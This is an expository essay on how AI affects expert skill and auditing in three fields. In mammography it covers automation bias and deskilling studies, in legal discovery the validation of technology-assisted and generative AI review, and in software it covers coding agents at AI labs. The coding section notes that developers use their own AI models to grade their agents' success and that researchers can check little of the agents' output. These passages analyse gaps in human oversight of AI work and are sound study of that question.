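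McCabe's result matters most for places that lack specialists. General radiologists read the screening mammograms of about 70% of American women, and with AI they found cancers at about the rate of specialists who also used it, 4.76 per 1,000. The specialists did not improve significantly with AI. But the workflow also included a Safeguard Review, in which a breast specialist looked at the images if the AI flagged a mammogram and the general radiologist did not recall the woman. The generalists' higher rate therefore came from a generalist, the AI and a specialist working together, and doesn't show that generalists became better readers. The arrangement resembles the division of labor Babbage described, with the scarcest expert handling only the cases that seem to need one.

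McCabe works for DeepHealth, which makes the system. The radiologists knew about the extra review, and this may have changed how readily they recalled women. The researchers had no data on interval cancers. On the reported figures, radiologists recalled about 11 more women for each additional cancer they found.

At Johns Hopkins, AI made no significant difference to the cancer detection rate, but the study was too small to rule out a gain as large as McCabe's. A rough 95% interval for the change runs from 1.2 fewer cancers per 1,000 to 1.8 more. The radiologists there also started from a much higher detection rate than McCabe's generalists. The software missed 15 of the 171 cancers found after the hospital adopted AI, so finding those 15 depended on a radiologist looking where it had marked nothing.

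### Reading beside a wrong prompt

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested how well readers keep looking when an AI prompts them. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening program, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms while equipment tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same 60 with prompts from a commercial AI. The researchers had deliberately included 14 cases in which the AI missed a cancer and another 14 in which it raised a false alarm.

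The AI missed 14 cancers. Readers working alone had a median sensitivity of 71% on these cases, or about ten cancers found, but with the AI it fell to 39%, or five or six. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's wrong advice or to miss what it fails to flag. On the AI's false alarms, readers did better with the AI, correctly clearing 39% of those cases compared with 21% without it.

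The eye-tracking suggests that a less thorough search was one reason. When readers used the AI on cancers it had missed, their gaze settled on 0.44 points per second, compared with 0.47 before. That change is small next to such a large fall in detection, so it is probably only part of the explanation. Some readers may have looked straight at a tumor and trusted the absence of a prompt. RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* describes an earlier study in which AI drew radiologists' attention toward suspicious areas and improved detection. Steering attention in this way does harm when the software is wrong.

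A developer could make the software mark more areas so that it misses fewer cancers, but readers would need more time to check them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers in Taib's experiment spent 34 seconds per case when there were four or more prompts and 25 seconds when there were none.

The experiment shows that wrong AI output can mislead experienced readers. It can't show how many cancers clinics miss this way, because the AI had overlooked a cancer in almost a quarter of the cases, far more than in real screening. Every reader also read the cases without AI first, so anything else that changed over the six weeks would distort the comparison. MASAI's higher overall sensitivity suggests that, in that program at least, the AI helped readers find more cancers than it led them to miss. Taib's readers had not lost their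 skill, since they had found most of the same cancers without AI six weeks earlier.

AI advice may mislead radiologists even when they decide before seeing it, though that precaution seems sensible. In an Italian experiment reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. When the advice came first, readers followed it in 36% of the altered cases presented that way. When they had to decide first, they switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one in 34%.

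Both figures fell to about 17 or 18% when readers saw heat maps of which parts of the image had influenced the AI. But the session with heat maps came last, after the readers had already practiced on the same images. The least experienced readers were misled most often, though there were only two readers at each level of experience.

### Unaided performance after using AI

Automation bias occurs while the AI is running, but a loss of skill would show when doctors work without it. Three recent studies looked for such a loss. Only one is in radiology, and the other two are in colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for polyps while AI highlights possible ones on the video.

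*Shifts in Pulmonary Nodule Detection After Stopping AI Assistance* covers three senior radiologists who had used AI for about 26 months to find nodules, small spots in the lung that are occasionally cancer. They turned it off and reread 980 chest CT scans that they had first reported before they started using it. They had originally reported nodules in 37.8% of the scans. They reported them in 26.5% on the reread, and in 43.2% when they read the scans again after three months without AI. Most of the change involved nodules of 5 millimeters or less.

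The study shows that reporting changed substantially, but it can't show whether accuracy did, because the researchers had no independent record of which scans contained nodules. The missing findings may have been real nodules, or the radiologists may have stopped reporting specks that didn't matter. A skill that faded and returned might explain the drop and the rise, but not why the last figure was higher than the first. The first reading was ordinary clinical work, while the later two were part of a study, and by the third the radiologists had seen the scans before.

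The best-known result comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). Four Polish centers introduced AI at the end of 2021 and then switched it on or off according to the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after it. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies before and 22.4% of 648 after. Pathologists confirm adenomas under a microscope, so this is a firmer measure than a count of reported nodules.

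The study's comparison of unaided work before and after AI arrived is observational, though some reviews call the study a randomized trial. The centers were taking part in a randomized trial, but it compared colonoscopies with and without AI. Other things also changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program in January 2022, and the centers used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Their total rose from 795 colonoscopies in the first period to 1,382 in the second. A busier schedule or a different mix of patients could have lowered detection. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex but had no data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which can strongly affect how much they find. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out this omission and adds that it is unclear whether every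 later patient was randomly assigned to go without AI.

The colonoscopies done with AI complicate the skill-loss explanation. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those patients, also below the earlier unaided rate, though not significantly after adjustment. This could mean that the AI only partly made up for a real loss of skill, or that something about those months lowered detection for everyone. The Polish team described its work as hypothesis-generating in its reply to letters from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) and others.

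In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more in 28.3% of patients before the AI period and 27.2% after it, not a significant change. Yuichi Mori worked on both this study and the Polish one. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. The Polish effect may therefore be a habit of relying on AI that wears off once the AI is gone, which would also fit the lung radiologists' recovery.

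The Norwegian trial doesn't rule out a lasting loss of skill either. Its 95% confidence interval for the experienced doctors is compatible with a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The doctors also estimated the size of each polyp themselves. Together, the three studies justify testing people regularly without AI, but they don't establish that AI reduces expert skill.

### Who checks the AI in use

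A biopsy or a few years of follow-up usually shows whether a woman had cancer, independently of both the reader and the software. The NHS screening program uses cases with known outcomes in PERFORMS (Personal Performance in Mammographic Screening), a test that all its readers must take. Each round has 60 examinations, and afterwards readers see how they compared with everyone else. The program considers these results together with each reader's record in actual screening.

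In 2023, AuntMinnie reported that Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham had given the same kind of test to a commercial AI and compared it with 552 human readers who had read the same cases. At the cutoff its developer suggested, the AI caught 84% of cancers and the readers caught 90%, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI correctly cleared 89% of the normal and benign cases, compared with 76% for the readers, a statistically significant difference. When the team moved the cutoff to match the average reader, the AI performed about as well as the readers. In one woman with cancer, the AI marked the tumor at a cutoff of 2.91 but missed it at 3.06.

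This comes close to an independent audit. People outside the developer choose the cases, the correct answers come from patients' later histories, and human scores indicate what a competent reader can do. But the test sets included only 70 breasts with cancer, too few to prove that the AI and the readers were equally good. The team also scored the AI only by itself. Taib's experiment, which Chen's group also ran, showed how much a reader's results can change when the AI is on the screen. PERFORMS could also reveal a decline in readers' unaided performance if they keep taking it without AI.

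A national test may also miss a problem in one hospital. Paola Clauser, a radiologist in Vienna, warns in an editorial that an update to the AI or the mammography machine may change performance without experienced radiologists noticing. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes her recommendation that every institution regularly test its AI on images representative of its own patients. Hospitals were already using a model to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, when an outside check cited by Sánchez found that its AUC was only 0.63. A local audit can be independent of the vendor, but not of the hospital that bought the software, and a small hospital may have nobody who can do it.

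Registries, which collect results from many clinics, can do some of this work. Norway's Gastronet, which supplied the data for Pedersen's team, records colonoscopies with an anonymous number for the doctor and the center. A registry could audit AI in the same way if clinics recorded which software and version they were using. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to report performance with and without AI separately, so that good results with AI can't hide a decline in results without it.

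Large sets of records have discredited a popular tool before, though slowly. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the breast radiologist Filippo Pesapane describes how American regulators approved computer-aided detection, an older kind of prompting software, hospitals adopted it widely and insurers paid for it. Years later, studies of hundreds of thousands of women failed to find the assumed benefit. The US regulator has now cleared more than 1,100 AI devices for radiology, by Pesapane's count.

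### How residents learn to read

All of these checks need radiologists who can read scans without help, and the doctors who will next fill that role are now residents training in the specialty. In *AI as Teammate*, Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026) call a newcomer's failure to acquire a skill "never-skilling". They distinguish it from "mis-skilling", in which a learner acquires a flawed version of the skill that looks like the real thing. They cite a survey in which 85.5% of medical trainees said they used AI for work such as clinical decisions, writing and research, while 97.1% had received no formal instruction in it.

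The Norwegian colonoscopy trial is among the few studies to measure what less experienced doctors retain after using AI. Seven of its doctors had performed between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies. With AI, the share of patients in whom they found a polyp of 5 millimeters or more rose from 31.9% to 39.5%. After AI was removed, their rate did not differ significantly from the original rate, adjusted for the mix of patients. AI improved their results while they used it, but it taught them little and did no measurable harm. Three of the seven performed only 14 to 25 colonoscopies in the last phase, and all seven had learned the basics before the trial. No comparable trial has followed radiology residents who used AI from their first day.

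Pesapane advises residents to form their own reading before opening the AI's, and to write a line whenever they and the software disagree. In the Italian experiment he led, however, reading first barely reduced the influence of wrong advice. It may still be worthwhile for residents, because it makes them practice the search and gives a supervisor something to correct. Van de Sande and colleagues propose scheduled periods with the AI off, similar to the requirements that pilots practice flying by hand.

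Triage may affect training more than prompts do, because it removes cases altogether. Without AI, MASAI's radiologists found only five cancers in every thousand women, so a resident has to read many mammograms to see a reasonable variety of tumors. Residents also learn from the normal ones what harmless tissue looks like. When two radiologists read each examination, a learner can easily work beside an experienced colleague, but triage removes much of the second reading. Under the Spanish arrangement, residents would never see two-thirds of the examinations unless the hospital set some aside for them.

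Hospitals could use part of the reading time that AI saves to teach residents with cases the software could have handled. But they adopt AI partly because they are short of breast radiologists, and a department that can't cover its ordinary reading will find it hard to set aside that time.

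## Legal document review by software

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand documents from the other, a stage called discovery. A large company may have to search millions of emails for the ones that fall within a demand. The company's own lawyers run the search, even though some of what they find may damage their client, and the opponent sees only what they hand over. Whether a document is relevant depends on a lawyer's view of what the case is about, and there is no test for it like the biopsy that eventually shows whether a radiologist read a mammogram correctly.

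Law firms used to give document review to junior lawyers. Later they gave much of it to contract reviewers (lawyers who work by the hour through staffing agencies), and then to software that learns from a lawyer's decisions. Whoever or whatever does the review, somebody has to know how much the search missed, and lawyers have been badly wrong about that.

### What keyword searches missed

*An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) tested keyword searching during a large corporate lawsuit. The defense had loaded almost 40,000 documents, about 350,000 pages, into an IBM system that could search every word. Its two lead lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and two paralegals who knew the case ran the searches. The paralegals revised each search until the lawyer who had requested it stated in writing that it had found more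 than 75% of the relevant documents.

The researchers measured recall, the share of all relevant documents that a search finds, and precision, the share of the documents it finds that are relevant. To estimate recall, they sampled parts of the collection that looked promising for relevant documents the searches had missed. They gave the samples to the lawyers, who didn't know that their searches had missed these documents. Over the 40 requests measured, precision averaged 79% and recall 20%. The recall figure was an upper limit because the samples covered only part of the collection.

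The searchers had failed to guess the words that people used. Critics of an accident called it an accident, while those who might be to blame wrote about an "unfortunate situation". One technical system appeared under five different names, and the researchers spent a 40-hour week tracing them without being sure they had found them all.

The lawyers didn't notice because they saw only what the searches returned, and about four in five of those documents were relevant. They were good at judging the documents they saw, and gave almost exactly the same answers when the researchers secretly showed them some of the documents again. But they couldn't tell from those documents how many relevant ones the searches had missed. Finding out took eight people six months and cost almost half a million dollars.

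### Contract reviewers and *Lola v. Skadden*

Contract review openly separates planning from execution. According to *Beyond the Bar*, a study of AI review, senior attorneys usually write a protocol that defines what counts as relevant, which can run to dozens of pages, and reviewers label documents according to it.

David Lola was one of these reviewers. According to Quimbee's *Lola v. Skadden, Arps, Slate, Meagher & Flom*, he was a lawyer licensed in California who lived in North Carolina, and from April 2012 he reviewed documents for the law firm Skadden through an agency. American law entitles most employees to overtime pay after 40 hours a week, but not lawyers who are practicing law. Lola sued for overtime, arguing that his work wasn't legal practice. Farrell Fritz's *When Do Contract Attorneys “Practice Law”?* (2015) reports his claim that the firm constrained him so tightly that he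 used no legal judgment.

A trial judge dismissed the suit, but the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, revived it in 2015. Above the Law's *Federal Appeals Court Says Doc Review Is NOT Real Legal Work* reproduces the main passage of the ruling. Both sides had agreed at the hearing that a reviewer doing tasks that "could otherwise be performed entirely by a machine" is not practicing law.

This sounds like Braverman's argument in a court opinion, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. The judges had to take Lola's allegations as true at that stage of the case, as *Second Circuit Revives Contract Attorneys Misclassification Suit* (Law and the Workplace, 2015) explains, so they never found that his work was mechanical. Both sides also had money at stake, since the firm would owe Lola overtime if the court considered his work mindless. They did agree that a lawyer's work can become too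 routine to count as law. Such work would also fall outside the profession's legal monopoly, which is the subject of *Lola v. Skadden and the Automation of the Legal Profession*, by Simon, Lindsay and colleagues.

### Training software on a lawyer's labels

In technology-assisted review (TAR), a lawyer labels some documents as relevant or irrelevant, and a model learns which features go with each label, then scores the remaining documents. The lawyer labels further batches until the predictions settle. Somebody chooses a cutoff score, and nobody reads the documents below it. In continuous active learning, a later version, the model retrains as reviewers work and keeps moving the documents most likely to be relevant to the front of the queue. TAR resembles record-playback in machining, since a skilled person does part of the job and the machine repeats it.

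The best-known evidence for technology-assisted review (TAR) comes from *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011). The paper used data from a 2009 research competition in which teams searched the same emails. Two teams that used software scored higher on a measure combining recall and precision than the official reviewers would have by reading everything. On average, people read only 1.9% of the documents in the software-assisted reviews.

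These were strong teams in a competition, and Grossman and Cormack note that one of the two successful methods used rules rather than a model trained on labeled documents. The result therefore shows what skilled people could do with software, but it doesn't show that any firm that buys a TAR product will do as well.

A year later, Andrew Peck, a federal magistrate judge in New York, accepted the method in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, which he believed was the first court opinion to do so (Peck, 2012). Five women had sued an advertising group for sex discrimination, and the defendant had about three million emails to search. The two sides had agreed to use TAR but disputed the details.

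Peck contrasted TAR with manual review, which he said firms gave to their most junior staff. In this case senior attorneys labeled the training documents, including a random sample of 2,399. The defendant promised to show the plaintiffs every label on nonprivileged documents, including those it considered irrelevant. After seven rounds of training, its lawyers would read another 2,399 documents from those the software had discarded. The defendant also wanted to stop at the 40,000 highest-scoring documents, because reviewing and producing them would cost $200,000. Peck refused to approve a cutoff before anyone had seen the results.

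The plaintiffs could therefore check the defendant's work much as an auditor would, but they needed technical help, which came from a vendor they had hired. The defendant had its own vendor, and Peck found it very useful to have both vendors in court, although neither spoke under oath.

### Checking what the software discarded

Auditors can use sampling to estimate recall for much less than Blair and Maron spent. Suppose software finds 36,400 relevant documents and discards 900,000. An auditor draws 1,500 of the discards at random, and a lawyer reads them and marks 6 as relevant. The estimated share of relevant documents among the discards, which lawyers call elusion, is 0.4%. Applied to all 900,000, this implies about 3,600 missed documents.

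recall = 36,400 / (36,400 + 3,600) = 91%

Another random sample might well have contained four or nine instead of six. The 95% range for the number missed is about 1,300 to 7,800, so recall could be anywhere from roughly 82% to 97%. Reading the sample would cost $7,500 at $5 a document, the defendant's estimate in *Da Silva Moore*. To halve the width of the range, the auditor would need about four times as many documents.

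The elusion rate can be low even when recall is poor, because the discard pile is so large. In *James v. Cerebras*, a California case, the two sides agreed in July 2026 to expect an elusion rate of no more than 3%, according to eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026). In the invented case, a 3% rate would mean 27,000 missed documents and a recall of only 57%.

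The estimate also depends on who reads the sample, and the reader often works for the side that wants a high figure. If an expert reads the same 1,500 documents and marks 9 as relevant, the estimated number missed rises to 5,400 and recall falls to 87%. A reader more lenient toward the software might mark only 3 as relevant and report 95%. If the expert also rejected half of the 36,400 documents that the software found, recall would be 18,200 out of 23,600, or 77%, although the software had not changed. Each document in the sample stands for 600 in the pile, so a single doubtful decision moves the result by more than a percentage point.

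Real reviewers disagree at least this much. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) analyzes a test in which contract reviewers rejected 34% of the documents that an expert considered relevant, and the expert rejected 61% of those the reviewers had accepted. It also compares earlier studies by overlap, the number of documents that two people both mark as relevant divided by the number that at least one of them does. Overlap between professional reviewers ranged from 0.16 to 0.35. One expert who judged the same documents twice had an overlap with himself of 0.60 to 0.81. Seniority doesn't remove the problem. *Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project* (Harbison, Grossman and colleagues) reports anomalous patterns even among experienced Irish barristers.

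What an audit can conclude depends on whether these disagreements are mistakes or honest differences of opinion. In *Da Silva Moore*, Peck cited research by Grossman and Cormack that attributed only about 5% of disagreements to borderline documents and most of the rest to human error. Careful reading would fix most of those errors. In 2026, however, Cormack and Grossman wrote that two reviewers can disagree without either being unreasonable. If so, an auditor can only report recall measured against a particular person's judgments. Having two people label the sample separately would still help, as would mixing in documents that the software accepted, without telling either person which ones they are.

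### Generative AI as the reviewer

In generative AI review, a lawyer describes in writing what counts as relevant, and a language model applies the description to each document without needing labeled training documents. *Beyond the Bar*, which tested GPT-4 on a live legal matter, notes that the protocol senior attorneys already write for human reviewers can serve as the prompt. This method is closer to numerical control than to record-playback, because the person who writes the instructions may read very few of the documents.

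In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave published a test of Relativity aiR, a leading product of this kind. The test compared aiR with a 24-person review team using an older TAR tool from the same vendor, on 45,004 documents from an archive of opioid litigation. Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* reports that aiR found 88% of the relevant documents and the team found 64%. Relativity's *Putting Gen AI to the Test* advertises a cut of about 98% in attorney review time.

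Cormack and Grossman obtained Redgrave's data and found that the figures for the AI and the older tool measured different tasks. The AI's selections counted without further review, while a document selected by the older tool counted only if a contract reviewer also approved it. The reviewers had rejected a third of the documents the expert wanted.

| Who makes the final decision | Recall with generative AI | Recall with the older TAR tool |
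|---|---|---|
| The software | 88% | 97% |
| Contract reviewers, after the software has selected documents | 60% | 64% |

The published comparison was between the 88% in the first row and the 64% in the second. Within either row, the AI has no advantage. But the 97% is not a practical result, because the older tool had put forward 34,409 of the 45,004 documents, and selecting that many at random would have found about three-quarters of the relevant ones. The fairer conclusion is that the tools perform about equally when they put forward a similar number of documents and the same people make the final decision.

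The AI still agreed with the expert more than the contract reviewers did. Its overlap with the expert was 0.42 when only the documents it rated clearly relevant were counted, compared with 0.32 for the reviewers. This may mean that the AI reads more consistently than a large team, or that the person who wrote its prompt happened to share the expert's view of the case.

Cormack and Grossman also trained their own TAR method on 2,000 of the contract reviewers' labels. It roughly matched the generative AI and agreed with the expert slightly more than the reviewers did. They designed this method, so they have an interest in the comparison. The test also covered only one case, and the expert marked only 73 of the 1,000 sampled documents as relevant. Redgrave keeps its prompts confidential, so outsiders can check the results but not repeat the work.

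### What the other side can demand to see

Commentators were arguing over the validation of generative AI review before a court ruled on it. Cameron (2026) describes in *Comment* a mock hearing he attended in March at Legalweek, a legal technology conference, where the judge accepted such a review because of its recall and precision. Cameron objected to treating those statistics as sufficient. A few months later, the plaintiffs in a real case couldn't get any statistics.

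In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, subscribers accuse the company of monopolizing its market. *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (Toal, Chepiga and Gotler, 2026) reports that LinkedIn first narrowed its files with 25 keyword searches. Relativity aiR then made the final decision on some 204,444 remaining documents, while people checked samples. The plaintiffs asked for the estimated elusion, the error rate and the number of people checking. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused the request in July 2026 because the plaintiffs had not identified a specific deficiency in what LinkedIn produced.

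In *Court greenlights generative AI for document review*, Peck (2026), now a lawyer in private practice, calls this the first federal ruling to accept AI making the final decisions. Nobody in the case had objected to that. Peck sees the ruling as an extension of *Da Silva Moore*, which he decided as a judge, but in that earlier case the plaintiffs were to see the labels and the final sample.

ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn’s Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* points out that only the side producing the documents has the data needed to measure elusion. The plaintiffs must therefore find any gap in the production without that data. Like the lawyers in 1985, they see only what a search returned, but their opponent ran the search. Even an elusion figure might not have revealed the gap, because a sample of what the AI rejected would not include documents that the keyword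 searches had already removed.

In *James v. Cerebras*, in the same federal district and month, the two sides agreed to much more. According to eDiscovery Today, they must disclose every prompt and report later changes within three business days. They must also sample the documents the AI discarded at a 95% confidence level with a margin of 2 percentage points, which takes about 2,400 documents. Minerva26's *You Can’t Compel What You Didn’t Negotiate* (2026) recommends that lawyers who want validation figures negotiate for them at the start of a case.

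Judges sometimes order a check themselves. JD Supra's *2026 eDiscovery Guidance from 2025 Cases* describes litigation against Uber in which the court let the company sample the plaintiffs' social media activity, see which items the plaintiffs' lawyers had marked as relevant, and negotiate over the rest. In Britain, according to ComplexDiscovery, the Competition Appeal Tribunal declined in December 2025 to require or forbid AI-assisted review in a case against Meta, and described the technology as acceptable where it supplements human review under rigorous checks.

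An opponent who inspects a review in this way is independent of the party being examined, but not neutral. This works best when both sides can afford experts. A judge can also appoint a special master, an outside lawyer or specialist who supervises a technical part of a case for the court, but this also costs money.

Few people have the skills to audit document review software. Grossman and Cormack, who also develop methods for technology-assisted review (TAR), report that courts in the United States, Ireland, the United Kingdom and Australia have relied on their work, directly or by reference, when approving TAR. Grossman wrote in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools* in January 2021 that no recognized body set standards for the tools or certified them. Vendors know most about how their products work, and they decide how much to disclose. One vendor, Relativity, declined to tell Cormack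 and Grossman how much extra use of its AI would cost.

### Where junior lawyers learn relevance

Document review was never an ideal apprenticeship. A contract reviewer in Lola's position, following a protocol without using any judgment, would have learned little about law. Many beginners therefore lost the chance to learn from review before AI arrived, when firms moved the reading to agencies. But those who read thousands of documents could see how people in a company write when they have something to hide, and learn to recognize evidence that no keyword search would have found. The person who labels a validation sample needs this ability.

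With technology-assisted review (TAR), people still read some of the documents. Senior lawyers labeled thousands of them to train a model, and in many workflows contract reviewers still read everything the model selected. Generative AI can remove both tasks, leaving people to write a prompt and check samples. If only senior lawyers do this work, newcomers will have little chance to practice reviewing documents.

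There is little evidence on whether this is already happening. Studies of AI review measure recall, precision and hours saved, but not what the reviewers learned. Economists have used payroll records to track the employment of junior programmers, but even equally good data on hiring in law would not answer the question, because a firm can hire as many graduates as before and give none of them documents to read.

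The validation sample could be used for teaching. A junior lawyer and an expert could label the same 1,500 documents separately and then discuss their disagreements. At a minute a document, each would spend about 25 hours reading. The exercise would give the junior lawyer practice with feedback and show how much the reported recall depends on one person's opinion.

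## Software development with AI agents

Companies have reorganized software development around AI faster than medicine or law, so any effect on skill should appear there early. Software development also matters to auditing because many of the people who could do technical audits of AI learn their trade there. Someone who has spent years finding out why a program failed, or why a test passed when it shouldn't have, can read an AI developer's evaluation code and see what it actually measures.

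### Kraft's prediction

The sociologist Philip Kraft applied Braverman's argument to programmers in *Programmers and Managers* (1977), claiming that managers were turning programming into routine work. One of their tools was structured programming, which builds a program from a few standard patterns and divides it into modules, each with a defined job. Its inventors wanted programs that people could understand and check. Kraft pointed out that it also let managers give a module to someone who cost less because they didn't know what the whole program was for. Ready-made software had a similar effect, as did the division between analysts who designed systems and coders who wrote them to the analysts' specifications.

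Kraft was right that the techniques would spread but mostly wrong about their effect on the occupation. Nearly everyone now writes software in modules. But modules made large programs manageable, so companies built much larger ones and needed people to decide how the pieces fit together. The number of people developing software grew for most of the next four decades, and they remained well paid. US labor statistics distinguish "computer programmers", who mainly write and test code, from "software developers", who also design it. By 2023 there were more than ten developers for every programmer. Changing job titles explain some of that gap, but the record up to 2023 looks much more like upgrading than deskilling.

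AI agents have revived the division of labor that Kraft described, in which some people decide what a program should do and others write it. Agents now write the code, so employers no longer need many low-paid coders to follow instructions. Experienced engineers may keep their skills and their jobs. Beginners are at greater risk because they used to gain their expertise by writing the code.

### What agents do and what people decide

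A coding agent is a language model that can read a company's code, edit files, run programs and act on the results. An engineer describes a goal, and the agent works toward it for minutes or hours, then proposes a change. Someone reviews the change before merging it into the shared code.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged, up from a few percent before February 2025. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave a similar figure for his company in April. The typical Anthropic engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. One Anthropic employee had not personally written any code for about five months.

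OpenAI's November report *Research acceleration* (2026) has the most detailed figures on where agents succeed, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results. In October, agents working without human help completed an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied even more by type of task. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

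Researchers may have learned which tasks to give to agents, so the increase doesn't measure better models alone. How OpenAI counts success also matters. *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier OpenAI report with the same main title, explained in September that an AI classifier judged the outcomes and that the charts left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Those are the tasks on which an auditor would most want an independent opinion. Anthropic likewise uses a Claude model to judge whether Claude's coding sessions succeeded. An outsider who uses these figures is therefore relying on both the developer and its AI.

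OpenAI says its staff still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to release a model. It also says high-level planning is a tiny part of what agents write. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months before OpenAI's report needed a person to intervene at least once. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) adds that OpenAI researchers complained of "AI slop" and of agents' poor research judgment. The researchers credited people with the sampled ideas behind one recent model, GPT-6 Astra, but said the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights for its successor.

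Anthropic has tested research judgment more directly. It picked 129 moments in real sessions when a researcher was about to take a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked what it would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, preferred the AI's suggestion to the researcher's 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best of April 2026. Because Anthropic chose moments when people had gone wrong, these results don't show that Claude has better judgment than its researchers. The improvement over five months is more informative, although a Claude model did the scoring.

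So far, agents have taken over much of the execution, while conception has stayed with the engineers who already did it. Those engineers now have far more work to oversee. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day in October. A researcher who spent a full eight-hour day checking would have about ten minutes for each hour of agent work. More than two-thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once at their daily peak.

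### How beginners learn when the agent writes the code

Anthropic gives its engineers harder tasks as they gain experience. For example, a newcomer fixes a broken export button, later investigates why a network slows down under heavy load, and eventually decides what the team should build next. Claude is now good at simple fixes and increasingly good at investigations. If it does both, newcomers will need another way to prepare for deciding what to build.

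*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), an Anthropic study by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, tested how AI help affects learning. They recruited 52 people, mostly junior engineers, who wrote Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. Everyone completed the same coding tasks with Trio, and a randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

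In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%. The difference was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill that a reviewer or auditor most needs. The effect size was 0.738 standard deviations, which would put the average AI user below about three-quarters of the people who worked without AI. The estimate is rough because the study had only 52 participants, and the data would fit a true difference of about 4 to 30 percentage points. AI also did not save a significant amount of time, partly because some participants spent many minutes writing questions to the assistant.

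Scores varied considerably among participants who used AI. Those who handed the task over, or who repeatedly asked the assistant to fix errors, generally scored below 40%. Among those who scored 65% or more, some asked only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves, while others asked for an explanation along with the code, or had the assistant write it and then asked questions until they understood it. But the groups were tiny, and because participants chose their own approaches, the higher scorers may have been more curious or capable to begin with.

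Other experiments have found both gains and losses in unaided performance. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes (2026) with 211 participants, in which access to an assistant raised scores on a later unaided test by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. It came mainly from people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had it generate text lost their gains when they worked without it. The paper also reports trials with 1,222 participants in total, in which help improved immediate performance but lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, mostly among people who asked for solutions rather than hints.

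These results suggest that AI can teach programming well if the learner asks for explanations and still does the work. A company that pays for finished code has little reason to insist on that. None of these experiments followed beginners for the years it takes to become an expert, so they can't show whether people who delegate early catch up later.

Beginners also learn from contact with colleagues, which AI seems to be reducing. OpenAI found that researchers were posting fewer requests for technical help in one of its main internal channels, and it saw no sign that they were asking people elsewhere. Several teams that held office hours for troubleshooting reported falling attendance in 2026, and one stopped holding them. OpenAI presents this as removing a bottleneck, which it probably does, but a colleague who answers a request for help often also explains why the problem arose, and learns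 what newcomers find confusing. An Anthropic employee described each question put to Claude instead of a colleague as "a lost bid for human collaboration."

### Young workers in payroll records

If employers stop hiring beginners, it hardly matters how well AI could teach them. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, examines whether this is happening, using monthly records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. It compares workers of different ages in occupations more and less exposed to AI, with software development among the most exposed.

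By mid-2025, the number of software developers aged 22 to 25 was nearly 20% below its late-2022 peak, while employment of older developers had held steady or grown. Across all the occupations most exposed to AI, the relative decline for this age group was 13% in an August 2025 paper and 16% in its November update. The 16% figure means that if a firm's young staff in the least exposed jobs stayed at 100, its young staff in the most exposed jobs would have fallen from 100 to 84. Pay changed much less than employment. The losses appeared where people used AI mainly to automate work, but not where they used it mainly to assist workers.

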